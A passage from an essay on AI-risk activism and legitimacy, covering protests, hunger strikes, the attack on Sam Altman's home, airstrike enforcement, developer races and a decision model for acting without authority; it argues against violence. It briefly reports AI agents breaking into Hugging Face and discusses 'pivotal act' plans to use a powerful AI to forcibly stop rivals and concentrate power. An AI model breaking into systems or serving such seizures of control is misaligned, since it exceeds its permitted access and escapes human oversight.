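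The findings about regimes are hard to apply to existential risks. A dictator can't rule if soldiers and civil servants stop obeying him, but an AI company can easily survive the disapproval of people who don't work for it. A strike by its engineers would be closer to what Chenoweth and Stephan studied than a sit-in by outsiders. Chenoweth has also found that nearly every campaign succeeded once 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. By contrast, nearly 200 people marched on the offices of three AI companies in San Francisco in March 2026, and Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports an organiser's claim that this was the country's biggest AI safety protest so far.

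The civil rights results apply to AI protest only a little better. Wasow found that nonviolent protest was most effective when the authorities attacked the marchers, because newspapers then reported the injustice, but the police in San Francisco offered Stop AI a place on the pavement. Civil rights protesters also needed to change the policy of only one country, while a halt to AI development in the United States alone would leave laboratories elsewhere free to continue.

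### Protests against AI companies

Most protest against AI is lawful. PauseAI, a confederation of groups in 17 countries, bars its members from civil resistance and direct action. It has still grown. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. More people probably signed up because of alarming news than because of any tactic.

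Some people find these limits too strict. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and founded Stop AI to do what PauseAI prohibited. In late 2025, Stop AI elected a leader who wanted to talk about more than extinction because he thought frightened people shut down. Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the softer message, stormed out of a planning meeting in November. He later disappeared after police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. Whether or not that warning was accurate, a small group that selects members for their sense of urgency may struggle to get all of them to follow its rules.

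Pull the Plug began in Britain in January 2026 and had about 300 members by the autumn. It also favours direct action, though its actions have so far been small. Its members have interrupted an AI conference with a speech and unfurled a banner at a dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was speaking.

Hunger strikers pressure companies without breaking the law or harming anyone else. Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 1 September 2025. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reports that Trazzi stopped after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days. The strikes received considerable press coverage, but neither company responded.

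Elliot Callender, who is 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026. His main demand was that the company stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. He also wanted Anthropic to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty and to warn users that AI might kill everyone, according to Davis in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*. Callender said he would stop if his health fell below limits he had set, or if he found a better use for his time. On 2 December he was on his tenth day.

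Callender is asking Anthropic to help bind its competitors through the treaty, which is his answer to the common objection that they would continue if Anthropic stopped. But he also told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that a fast of more than 40 days would be bad press for the company. Russell's Committee of 100 mixed persuasion and pressure in the same way. A company can give in to bad publicity without being persuaded, but Callender leaves the decision with the company and risks only his own health.

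### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody attacked Altman's home in San Francisco while his family was inside, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and booked him on suspicion of attempted murder and arson. He had written online about the existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Two days later, police arrested two other people over a shooting outside the house. They had no reported connection to the first suspect.

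Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes PauseAI's statement that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Stop AI denied involvement and said it sought to protect human life. Many people with no ties to either group joked about the attack online or praised it, as others had after the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. Online comments don't measure public opinion, but they suggest that anger at wealthy executives can make violence popular even without a belief that AI could cause human extinction.

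Critics nevertheless blamed people who warn of extinction. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* called the condemnations sincere but argued that the ideas behind the movement would keep radicalising people. Transformer replied that decades of dire climate warnings had not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. That comparison is reassuring about warnings in general, but some are reckless. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had earlier parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after recordings surfaced in which he spoke of burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the laboratories down.

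### Are believers who reject violence inconsistent?

*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. The Dossier calls this gap a contradiction and asks what moral framework allows people only to write articles and give speeches if AI will probably kill everyone soon. This repeats the argument from the stakes, which seems to imply that once lawful methods have failed, believers should either support violence or admit that they don't believe their own warnings.

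The charge is more serious than some of the people accused admit. Most people, not only utilitarians, think a bystander may use force against a man who is about to set off a bomb. If AI developers are about to kill everyone, it seems that bystanders should be permitted to use force against them too.

But the bomber intends to kill, and stopping him saves his victims. AI developers mostly believe that their work is safe or beneficial, and each contributes only a little to any danger. The people around them, such as Altman's family, contribute nothing and have done nothing to lose their right to safety. Even someone who thinks that very high stakes can override moral constraints would need good reason to believe that the violence would prevent the catastrophe.

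There is no good reason to believe that violence against a company would prevent a catastrophe, because many companies in several countries are building the same technology. If the second-best company is three months behind the best, destroying the best would delay the danger by about three months, and the new leader might be less careful. Frightened companies would also become more secretive, making it harder for outsiders to discover what they were building. The Dossier asks what believers should do if democracy proves too slow. Even if lawful methods failed and the situation became more desperate, violence would be no more effective.

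Violence would also make an international treaty on AI less likely, which is the best remaining hope of preventing extinction and what most people who expect extinction from AI want. A treaty requires rival governments to trust one another and companies to admit inspectors, and officials will be less willing to listen to a movement they associate with attempted murder. The radical flank experiments, in which violent extremists made moderates more popular, are weak evidence against this, because participants were judging groups they had only read about and weren't deciding whether to ratify a treaty. A gain in popularity also wouldn't justify what the extremists had done to their victims.

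Finally, the attacker acts on his own certainty, which exposes his decision to the unilateralist's curse. Other people hold opposite beliefs with equal confidence. Someone convinced that advanced AI will soon cure cancer could claim the same right to attack campaigners who want to delay AI.

So a person can consistently expect extinction and reject violence. The Dossier is still partly right that the ideology has no "logical ceiling". A believer who rejects violence only because it wouldn't work has to concede that she would support it if it would. But nearly everyone who thinks that killing Hitler in 1939 would have been right has to make the same concession. Accepting that violence could be right in some imaginable case doesn't give anyone a reason to commit it in this one.

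### Airstrikes under a treaty

Critics who accuse the movement of encouraging violence often cite Yudkowsky's March 2023 *Time* article, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down". He called for an international agreement to close the large computing clusters that train AI, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. To enforce it, he wrote, countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought that preventing extinction from AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of one.

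In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate held after the attack on Altman's home, the AI engineer John Alioto considers the article violent rhetoric. The podcaster Liron Shapira replies that any strictly enforced law relies on force as a last resort, and that nobody would be attacked under a treaty unless somebody broke it. Both men condemn lawless violence.

Shapira is right that the article doesn't support private attacks. Under the kind of treaty he defends, governments would publish the rule in advance, apply it to everyone, and give a violator the chance to comply before using force. The man who attacked Altman's home did none of these things. But an airstrike can still kill innocent people, and one against a nuclear power could start the kind of war that the treaty's supporters also fear. Governments would need to be very sure what a building contained before striking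 it.

Alioto also accused Shapira of misstating Yudkowsky's position, and the accusation is fair on one important point. Shapira defends strikes on a country that has violated a democratically agreed treaty, but Yudkowsky's article refers to a country outside the agreement. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so bombing a country that had refused to join would require some other authority. The UN Security Council could provide it, but any permanent member could veto the request.

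## Who may decide for everyone

A government that bombs a foreign data centre without a treaty makes a decision for the whole world. So do the engineers working there, if their work could kill everyone. Both need some right to make that decision, and good intentions don't give them one.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

In 1999 some people began to worry that a new particle collider at Brookhaven might destroy the Earth. Its collisions could in theory produce a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would turn everything it touched into more of itself. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature and have not destroyed the Moon or the stars. One group calculated that the chance of a catastrophe in ten years of operation was below two in 100 million.

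Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that with six billion people alive, this limit still allowed 120 expected deaths. The second group's most cautious assumptions allowed 60,000. These are upper limits, so the true risk could be zero, and there were also convincing theoretical reasons to think that killer strangelets could not form. But the second group had at first described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The first group said its own figure showed that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, though that figure would allow a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

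The second group withdrew its reassurances after Kent criticised them. As he understood it, the US government had already approved the experiment, partly because of those reassurances.

Kent's main complaint is that theoretical physicists and administrators decided what chance of destroying the planet was acceptable, although they did not represent the public and were not experts in risk policy. He compared their standard with the rules that limit radiation hazards, under which the risk of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. With six billion people, that is about one expected death every 170,000 years.

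One man may have set the limit on acceptable risk for the first atomic bomb test. Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American bomb project, reportedly said that he would have called off the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. With the world's population in 1945, a risk of that size amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. When Kent asked the physicist Hans Bethe about the figure, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up.

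Kent's limit is probably too strict to use. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that any calculation of a tiny risk may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is far greater than 10⁻¹⁵. No calculation alone could therefore show that an experiment meets his standard. His advice on procedure is more practical. He wants people to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, with experts who have no stake in it taking part in the debate, so that a laboratory can't pick a limit that its own machine happens to meet.

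Even this would not give everyone at risk a say. Nobody can ask eight billion people for permission, and if each had a veto, no aircraft could take off. People accept the risk from planes overhead partly because they can fly too, and because governments that answer to them regulate the airlines. But a Kenyan farmer gets little from an American collider and can't vote for the government that approves it.

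### Moving an asteroid from one country to another

Preventing a disaster can also put people in danger without their consent. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit Portugal in twenty years and kill a million people. A spacecraft can push it slowly, which moves the predicted point of impact eastwards across the map until the asteroid misses the Earth. If the spacecraft breaks down before then, the asteroid lands somewhere along that path. Say there is a 90% chance of a miss and a 10% chance that the asteroid hits Turkey and kills two million people.

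The mission would cut the expected deaths from a million to 200,000, but all the remaining risk would fall on Turkey, which was safe before. Portugal shouldn't decide this alone. Giving Turkey a veto isn't fair either, because it could then let a million people in Portugal die to avoid a one-in-ten risk to itself.

Kent's advice about agreeing on limits early would help here. Before astronomers find the asteroid, each country is about as likely to be in Portugal's position as in Turkey's, so all could accept a rule that reduces total deaths, provided any country that takes on new danger gets help from the others with evacuation and compensation. In 2008, an association of former astronauts urged the United Nations to settle such questions in advance. Space agencies now have an advisory group that plans deflection missions, but it can't order one.

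If the asteroid were large enough to cause extinction, Turkey would have little reason to object, since its people would die anyway. A government that claims the authority to act against an existential risk therefore has to show that the people it endangers already face that risk.

### Who defines the danger

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the people who study existential risk for much the same reason that Kent criticised the physicists. They describe the field's most influential framework as a "techno-utopian approach" with three main parts: transhumanism, the hope of radically improving human beings through technology; total utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the greatest possible sum of well-being; and a strong form of longtermism. Few people accept all three, and Cremer and Kemp argue that a small group with such unusual values should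 not define and manage risks for everybody else.

These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Someone who wants humanity to settle other galaxies might call it a catastrophe if we became a peaceful farming society that never left Earth, though many people would be glad to live there. Cremer and Kemp also worry about the remedies this way of thinking encourages, such as the mass surveillance Bostrom described. They want researchers to study extinction separately from longtermist ethics, and they want a wider range of people to help decide which risks to take.

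The movement against AI risk is still demographically narrow. Transformer described the crowd at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. The movement's makeup is weak evidence about whether its warnings are correct. Astronomers who track asteroids are also a small and unrepresentative group, and a public vote would not make their tracking more accurate.

Experts can answer whether a virus could kill everyone, which a vote can't settle. But virologists have no special authority to decide how large a chance of extinction is worth taking for a new vaccine, or what kind of future would be a tragedy. The public can answer those questions. These roles overlap somewhat, because experts choose which dangers to investigate and their values affect that choice.

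Public participation can be too slow for some emergencies, and officials may ignore the result. In 2019 France asked 150 randomly chosen citizens how to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. They met for nine months, heard from experts and evidently learned enough about a technical subject to make 149 detailed proposals, but the government and parliament later weakened or dropped many of them.

Rich companies can also influence what the public hears. In 2025 AI investors and executives started a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict regulation. Money can influence small groups of experts too. Cremer wrote that some people had urged her and Kemp not to publish their paper, because they feared it would upset the field's funders.

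Future people can't take part in the decision, although extinction would deprive them of any life. A representative who cast one vote for each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people would outvote everyone now alive by more than a million to one, and no future person could dismiss her. Wales has a commissioner for future generations with far less power, who advises public bodies but can't overrule them. Experts can't consult future people any more than voters can, so the absence of future people is a poor reason to leave the decision to experts.

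### The careful developer

The companies that build advanced AI have made one of these decisions for everyone. Several of their leaders say the technology could cause human extinction, and they build it anyway. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* quotes a summary of their usual argument, which is that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so it is better for their own company or country to build it first.

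A careful company can sometimes make everyone safer by joining the race to build AI. Suppose a careless company's AI would have a 30% chance of causing extinction, and a careful company's 10%. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30%. If it enters and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 20%, which saves 800 million people in expectation. But competition may also make both companies skip tests. If that raises the careful company's risk to 25% and the careless company's to 45%, the total risk is 35%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

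Founders are poorly placed to judge which case they are in, because nearly all of them think theirs is the careful company. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which they wanted to be more careful still. Sharma and Monalisa observe in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. The physicists who began work on an atomic bomb because they feared a German one had reasoned similarly.

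Lowering the risk of a catastrophe doesn't give a company the right to impose the remaining risk on everyone else. A good driver might join a street race to keep a worse driver from winning, but pedestrians would probably prefer that he call the police. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes this objection to Anthropic. Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, but the article argues that such a process would start by deciding whether to build the technology at all, and no one voted to build it.

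Developers can answer that no one voted for electricity or the internet either, and that no police force covers the whole world. The first answer fails if they believe their own estimates of the danger, since nobody expected the internet to kill everyone. The second is more serious, because if no authority will stop a careless company, a careful one must either compete with it or let it go ahead alone, and both options are bad. This is a reason to compete while asking governments to take over the decision, but not to oppose them when they try.

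### Plans for one decisive act

Some people who fear AI have hoped that the first careful group to build a very powerful system would use it for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example is a machine that destroys all the world's advanced AI chips. He doesn't think this is the best option, but it shows how large the act would have to be.

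In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a group's plan to overpower everyone else does harm long before the group can carry it out. Rival companies and governments have good reason to fear such a group, so they will race against it or try to stop it. The group's own members may also find it hard to trust one another, since they have all accepted the idea of a few people forcing their will on the rest of the world.

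Critch also thinks that people planning a pivotal act underestimate others. A group with an AI that could destroy every chip could use it to demonstrate the danger to governments, which could then control the chips. The world would get the same safety through many institutions doing their own jobs. This assumes that governments respond in time, and they might not if a rival were only weeks from finishing its own AI. But the people planning the pivotal act assume that their AI will do exactly what they tell it, which is at least as doubtful.

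Even a perfectly obedient AI would then leave a few people more powerful than every government. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers want. The estimate is largely guesswork. Most of the 23% comes from routes involving heads of government. Routes involving a company leader alone account for only about eight percentage points, mainly because the company's own government could stop it. A company planning a pivotal act would have to get past that safeguard.

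Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a broader criticism in *Towards More Cooperative AI Safety Strategies* (2024). He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", because its strategies tend to increase its own power. Its members raise large sums, take jobs at the leading companies and place sympathetic people in government. Ngo doesn't accuse them of selfishness, and he accepts that good causes need some power. But other groups push back because they can't see the members' motives, and selfish people would do many of the same things.

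Ngo recommends that the community focus more on legitimacy, for example by informing the public or by designing ways to keep AI from concentrating power. He also thinks officials' competence matters more than whether they already worry about AI, because competent people will recognise the danger as it becomes more obvious. Relying on competence is risky if the danger becomes obvious only when it is too late. Focusing on legitimacy does not have this drawback, and it would also protect the community from the self-deception that Yudkowsky warns about.

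### The dispute over stopping alone

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote on 8 September 2026 that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that his posts drew more than 100 million views. Many people thought his colleagues should leave too and the careful companies should stop.

Scott Alexander opposed the strategy "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA) in his post "Against SURA". He defines SURA as demanding that companies that take the danger seriously stop, that their worried employees quit, and that worried countries ban or heavily restrict AI progress, all regardless of whether anyone else does the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes this definition in his reply of 2 November.

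Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a worldwide pause, but he doubts it will happen. He groups the alternatives as Plan C. In Vitalik Buterin's summary of Plan C (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the careful companies would first extend their lead over the others. When AI was about to become extremely dangerous, they would pause together and use that lead to make one system safe, then release it just before the careless companies caught up. If the careful companies stop now, they will have no lead to use.

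Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that a worldwide pause is unlikely and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on something like Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. He also thinks that resignations like Coxon's clearly help raise the alarm, which fits the jump in PauseAI's sign-ups that week. He doubts that the two sides differ as much in practice as they seem to, since hardly anyone wants to rely on unilateral stopping alone.

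Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, also proposes that a company halt its work on more powerful models, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if no other company follows. A company with a six-month lead that tried this for two months would lose at most a third of that lead. Alexander instead proposes that companies promise to pause if the others do. Irving doubts that this is always easier to arrange than a unilateral pause, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

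In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander stresses that he wants a mutual pause first. If bargaining fails, he says, the better side should not surrender. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

Pace answers with a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government. Another group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too.

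Pace's comparison describes the companies better in one respect. Ukraine has a right to defend itself, and its army fights on behalf of a state, but nobody has authorised an AI company to risk the lives of people in every country. Alexander's nuclear example is harder to dismiss, because nuclear deterrence also endangers people who never agreed to it. Pace's comparison is also weaker in another respect, because Mexico has a government that can arrest both groups and the world has no equivalent. Pace's argument is therefore a reason for governments to restrain every company, but it is much less useful to an Anthropic employee deciding what to do if governments refuse.

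Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Plan C assumes "we are the good guys". He cites Alexander's own earlier praise of logical debate as an asymmetric weapon, meaning one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. A lead in AI, like violence, works equally well for anyone. A Chinese company that considers itself careful could adopt Plan C for the same reasons, and the two groups would then race each other, each believing it was protecting the world from the other.

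In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25% and thought a really good version of Plan C had a better than 90% chance of working. Even if he is right, a 10% chance of failure means 800 million expected deaths. The people carrying out Plan C would be accepting that risk for everyone.

Stopping needs no such permission. An employee who resigns decides only about her own labour, a company has no duty to train a larger model, and a country may ban dangerous work on its own territory. They can also start again if they were wrong. Alexander's objection to SURA is therefore about its effects. It could be correct, but the objection from legitimacy applies mainly to his own plan.

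### What companies say about public control

AI companies increasingly say they want governments to help set the pace of AI development. In March 2026 protesters asked them to commit to stopping if every other company did. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already agreed informally to something like this. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new safety policy did not include a commitment.

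Amodei has gone further in public since then. Obsolete quotes him telling an interviewer in February 2026 that representative governments might one day help write the principles that guide Anthropic's AI, though not yet, "because the legislative process is so slow". In September he told CBS that he wondered about "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments. He feared that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

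The agreement that he and five other executives signed with President Trump on 29 September gave governments much less. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the agreement leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Governments in the Global South had no part in it.

Anthropic also circulated a draft federal law that autumn. According to Rob Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the Commerce Secretary could have halted the training of a model only by proving to a court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would have expired after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin found it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would have justified an order. The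 draft would also have taken powers away from individual states, including the power to halt a dangerous model.

A company may reasonably want a court to check officials who could otherwise shut it down for political reasons. But this draft put nearly all the burden on the government. If an order to stop is mistaken, a company loses some weeks of work, while a mistaken refusal could kill everyone.

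The policy advocate Nathan Calvin cited the draft, along with the company's decision to drop its earlier promises to stop unilaterally, when he asked what sort of company Anthropic really was. In Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei's answer includes costly safety measures, such as delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. These are evidence that he is sincere, but they are all decisions that Anthropic made for itself.

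On 30 November Amodei published five principles for AI legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that they include a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations those agencies license. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a model's training as well as its release, after following a set administrative process. This power looks stronger than the one in the draft law, though much depends on how long the process takes. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company.

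Under Amodei's principles, an American agency could refuse or accept a risk on behalf of people everywhere. The joint governance he mentioned to CBS would give some other countries a say, but he said it would be "the work of years". Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

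## Weighing legitimacy against urgency

Joint governance that takes years to arrange cannot help against a danger that arrives in months. Someone who expects this has to judge whether survival is more likely if they act now without authority or if they leave the matter to institutions that may be too slow. A simple model shows what the comparison depends on, though its numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them for a real danger.

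### A model of the choice

Suppose a woman is considering an action that would bypass the proper institutions. Let *q* be the chance that her diagnosis is right. If it is right, the action cuts the chance of catastrophe by *a* percentage points, and if it is wrong, the action raises it by *b* points. Acting also closes off a legitimate route, such as a law or a treaty, that would have cut the chance by *r* points on average. Judged by survival alone, the action is better only if

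*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b* > *r*

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 2 and *r* is 0.5. If she has a 60% chance of being right, the action cuts the risk by 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 points on average. This is less than *r*, so she should leave things to the institutions. If she has an 80% chance of being right, the action cuts the risk by 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 points on average. This is more than *r*, so she should act. With these values, she should act only if her chance of being right is above 62.5%.

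The value of survival cancels out of the inequality because it multiplies both sides. At 60%, the action saves 32 million of the people now alive in expectation, and the legitimate route saves 40 million. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count instead, the figures are 40 trillion and 50 trillion, so the legitimate route still saves a quarter more. "Everyone will die" is therefore a reason to take some route to survival, but not a reason to prefer one route over the other. The stakes do matter when the downside of acting is something other than a lower chance of survival, such as a scientist's embarrassment, which stays the same however many lives are at risk.

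*r* includes only what a group gives up by acting. A group that publishes a warning can still lobby for a treaty, so it may give up nothing. If a break-in would halve the chance of a treaty, *r* is half the treaty's expected benefit.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to lower *q* when many other people could have taken the same action and haven't. Lowering it from 70% to 60% changes the answer here.

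### Real and false urgency

Urgency makes *r* smaller. Suppose a law would cut the risk by one point, and the legislature has an even chance of passing it in time, so *r* is 0.5. If the deadline moves from two years away to three months, that chance might fall to 10% and *r* to 0.1. An action that cuts the risk by 0.4 points is now better than waiting for the law, although the action and the evidence for it have not changed.

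But a shorter deadline leaves less time to check the diagnosis. If haste lowers *q* from 60% to 52%, the action cuts the risk by only 0.08 points, and the legitimate route is better again. Showing that nobody else will act in time is not enough to justify acting. Even when the institutions have no chance at all, she needs to be right more than half the time if a mistake would do as much harm as success would do good. If a mistake would do three times as much harm, she needs to be right more than 75% of the time.

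Someone who wrongly believes the deadline is close may give up a route that would cut the risk by 0.5 points for an action that would cut it by 0.4. In expectation, 8 million more people would die. She is also likely to skip a check she had time for. Suppose a month's work would settle whether her diagnosis is right, but the action has only a one-in-three chance of still being possible afterwards. Even with *r* at 0.1, waiting would cut the risk by 0.48 points on average, compared with 0.4 for acting at once, because she would no longer risk acting on a wrong diagnosis.

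Claims of urgency are hard to test. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, point out that events can't disprove a prediction of disaster that has no date. Snow gave a date in 1960, so we know he was overconfident. It is reasonable to ask anyone who says time is running out when the last chance to act will pass and what would change her mind. If the date passes and she simply announces another, her diagnosis deserves less trust.

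The convenience of emergency powers gives governments a further reason to exaggerate urgency. According to Gross (2003), Israeli governments at first issued emergency regulations fairly sparingly and mainly for security, but from 1974 they issued them almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. One scholar he cites found that officials had often ordered employees back to work when nothing was especially urgent or when milder measures were available. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall and then said "I didn't need to do this", as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recalls.

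### Speech, a hunger strike and a suspended parliament

Blunt speech is usually easy to justify. Suppose an adviser's public warning would cut the risk by 0.01 points if she is right and raise it by 0.005 if she is wrong, perhaps by provoking a backlash. Either way, she would lose some private influence that could have cut the risk by 0.001 points. She should speak if she has more than a 40% chance of being right. The threshold would be higher for someone with unusual access to a minister who is about to decide.

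A hunger striker leaves the legitimate routes open, because the company and the legislature can still decide as they like. But the effect is probably tiny, since the strikes outside AI companies in 2025 got no response from the companies. Suppose his fast would cut the risk by one in a billion if he is right and raise it by half as much if he is wrong. At a 60% chance of being right, it saves about three lives in expectation. When an action changes the risk this little, its ordinary harms matter again. The benefit might justify some damage to his health, but it is a weak reason to die.

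Suspending parliament could have a much larger effect on the risk in either direction. The record of emergency powers is a reason to set *b* high, because the government might keep its powers or use them to protect a mistaken policy from criticism. If the suspension would either cut the risk by 2 percentage points or raise it by 4, and parliament's own response would have cut it by 1, the government needs to be more than 83% sure that the suspension would cut the risk. If parliament can't respond in time, the threshold falls to 67%.

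Even then, suspending parliament is justified only if it is better than milder emergency measures. A law might let ministers close laboratories for two weeks until parliament can meet. Suppose this power would cut the risk by 1.5 points if the diagnosis is right and raise it by 0.5 if the diagnosis is wrong. At an 80% chance of being right, it cuts the risk by 1.1 points on average, while the suspension cuts it by only 0.8. When parliament is too slow to pass a law, that is usually a reason to act before it meets, but hardly ever to stop it from meeting.

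### What the numbers leave out

The model gives two actions the same value if they have the same effect on survival, even if one blocks a door and the other kills an innocent biologist. Anyone who accepts moral constraints has to apply them separately. The model also leaves out the claims of people harmed by the action. If Portugal endangers Turkey by deflecting an asteroid, the model can't be used to work out what Portugal owes the Turks or whether it should have consulted them.

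Gross makes a related point using the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's distinction between the "obvious question" of what to do and the "tragic question" of whether any option is free of serious wrongdoing. Officials can use the model to answer at most the obvious question, so they may still have dirty hands after following it.

In practice, the person who wants to act usually estimates all four numbers herself. If her judgment is biased, she can get the answer she wants by raising *q* a little and lowering *b* a little.

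### Tests that rely less on the actor's estimates

People have proposed simpler tests for such decisions. They guard against different errors and take very different amounts of time.

| Test | Main error it guards against | Time needed in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Last resort | Overlooking a better route | Possibly months or years |
| Reversibility | Doing lasting harm by mistake | Almost none |
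| Stating one's reasons publicly | Making a special exception for oneself | Almost none |
| Independent agreement | Overconfidence in the diagnosis | Minutes to weeks |
| Authority granted in advance, with an expiry date | Powers that outlast the danger | Little, if the law already exists |

Just war theory, which addresses when states may fight, requires that war be a last resort. *The Condition of Last Resort* notes that traditional and revisionist theorists generally accept this requirement, though whether it is defensible depends on how one interprets it. Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, wants to abandon it. He quotes Walzer's remark that taken literally it would forbid every war, because "there is always something else to do". A weaker version requires states to try only peaceful options that have a reasonable chance of working, but the delay may still do harm.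 Suppose a war has a 60% chance of stopping an aggressor now, but only a 20% chance in a year, once he has rearmed. Sanctions would take that year and have a 30% chance of stopping him. Trying sanctions first, and going to war if they fail, gives a 44% chance of success overall, compared with 60% for going to war now.

Aloyo also points out that sanctions can kill more innocent people than force would. He would compare the harms directly, under the existing requirement that a war be proportionate. That is good advice when the harms are known, but someone who is guessing at them, and who may be attracted to drastic action, still has reason to list the alternatives and explain why each would fail.

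Ord's warning against irreversible unilateral acts is easy to apply quickly. A government that pauses a line of research by mistake can let it resume, but nobody can recall published instructions for making a virus. The test's weakness is that doing nothing can also be irreversible, for example if governments miss the last chance to deflect an asteroid.

In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule collects objections that American statesmen and judges, including Alexander Hamilton, made to precautions in a constitution. They argued that such precautions may be futile, endanger other values or create the risk they were meant to prevent. All three objections could apply to a strict ban on irreversible acts. The critics also argued that precautions may be unnecessary because people can remedy abuses afterwards, which is a poor argument when the possible harm is extinction.

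**Stating one's reasons publicly.** Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), a large state can't announce its plan to absorb a small neighbour because the small states would unite against it. The entry also describes how this test can err in both directions. A despot whom nobody can resist could safely announce his plans, while police could not announce the date of a justified raid on the mafia.

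Kant's publicity test can pass unjust policies, but this is less serious than it looks, because Kant never claimed that every policy that passes is just. Surprise police raids can pass the test if the police publish a general rule that allows them. A saboteur would have to publish a rule that lets anyone secretly destroy a laboratory they are convinced will end the world, and she would probably not want everybody else to follow that rule.

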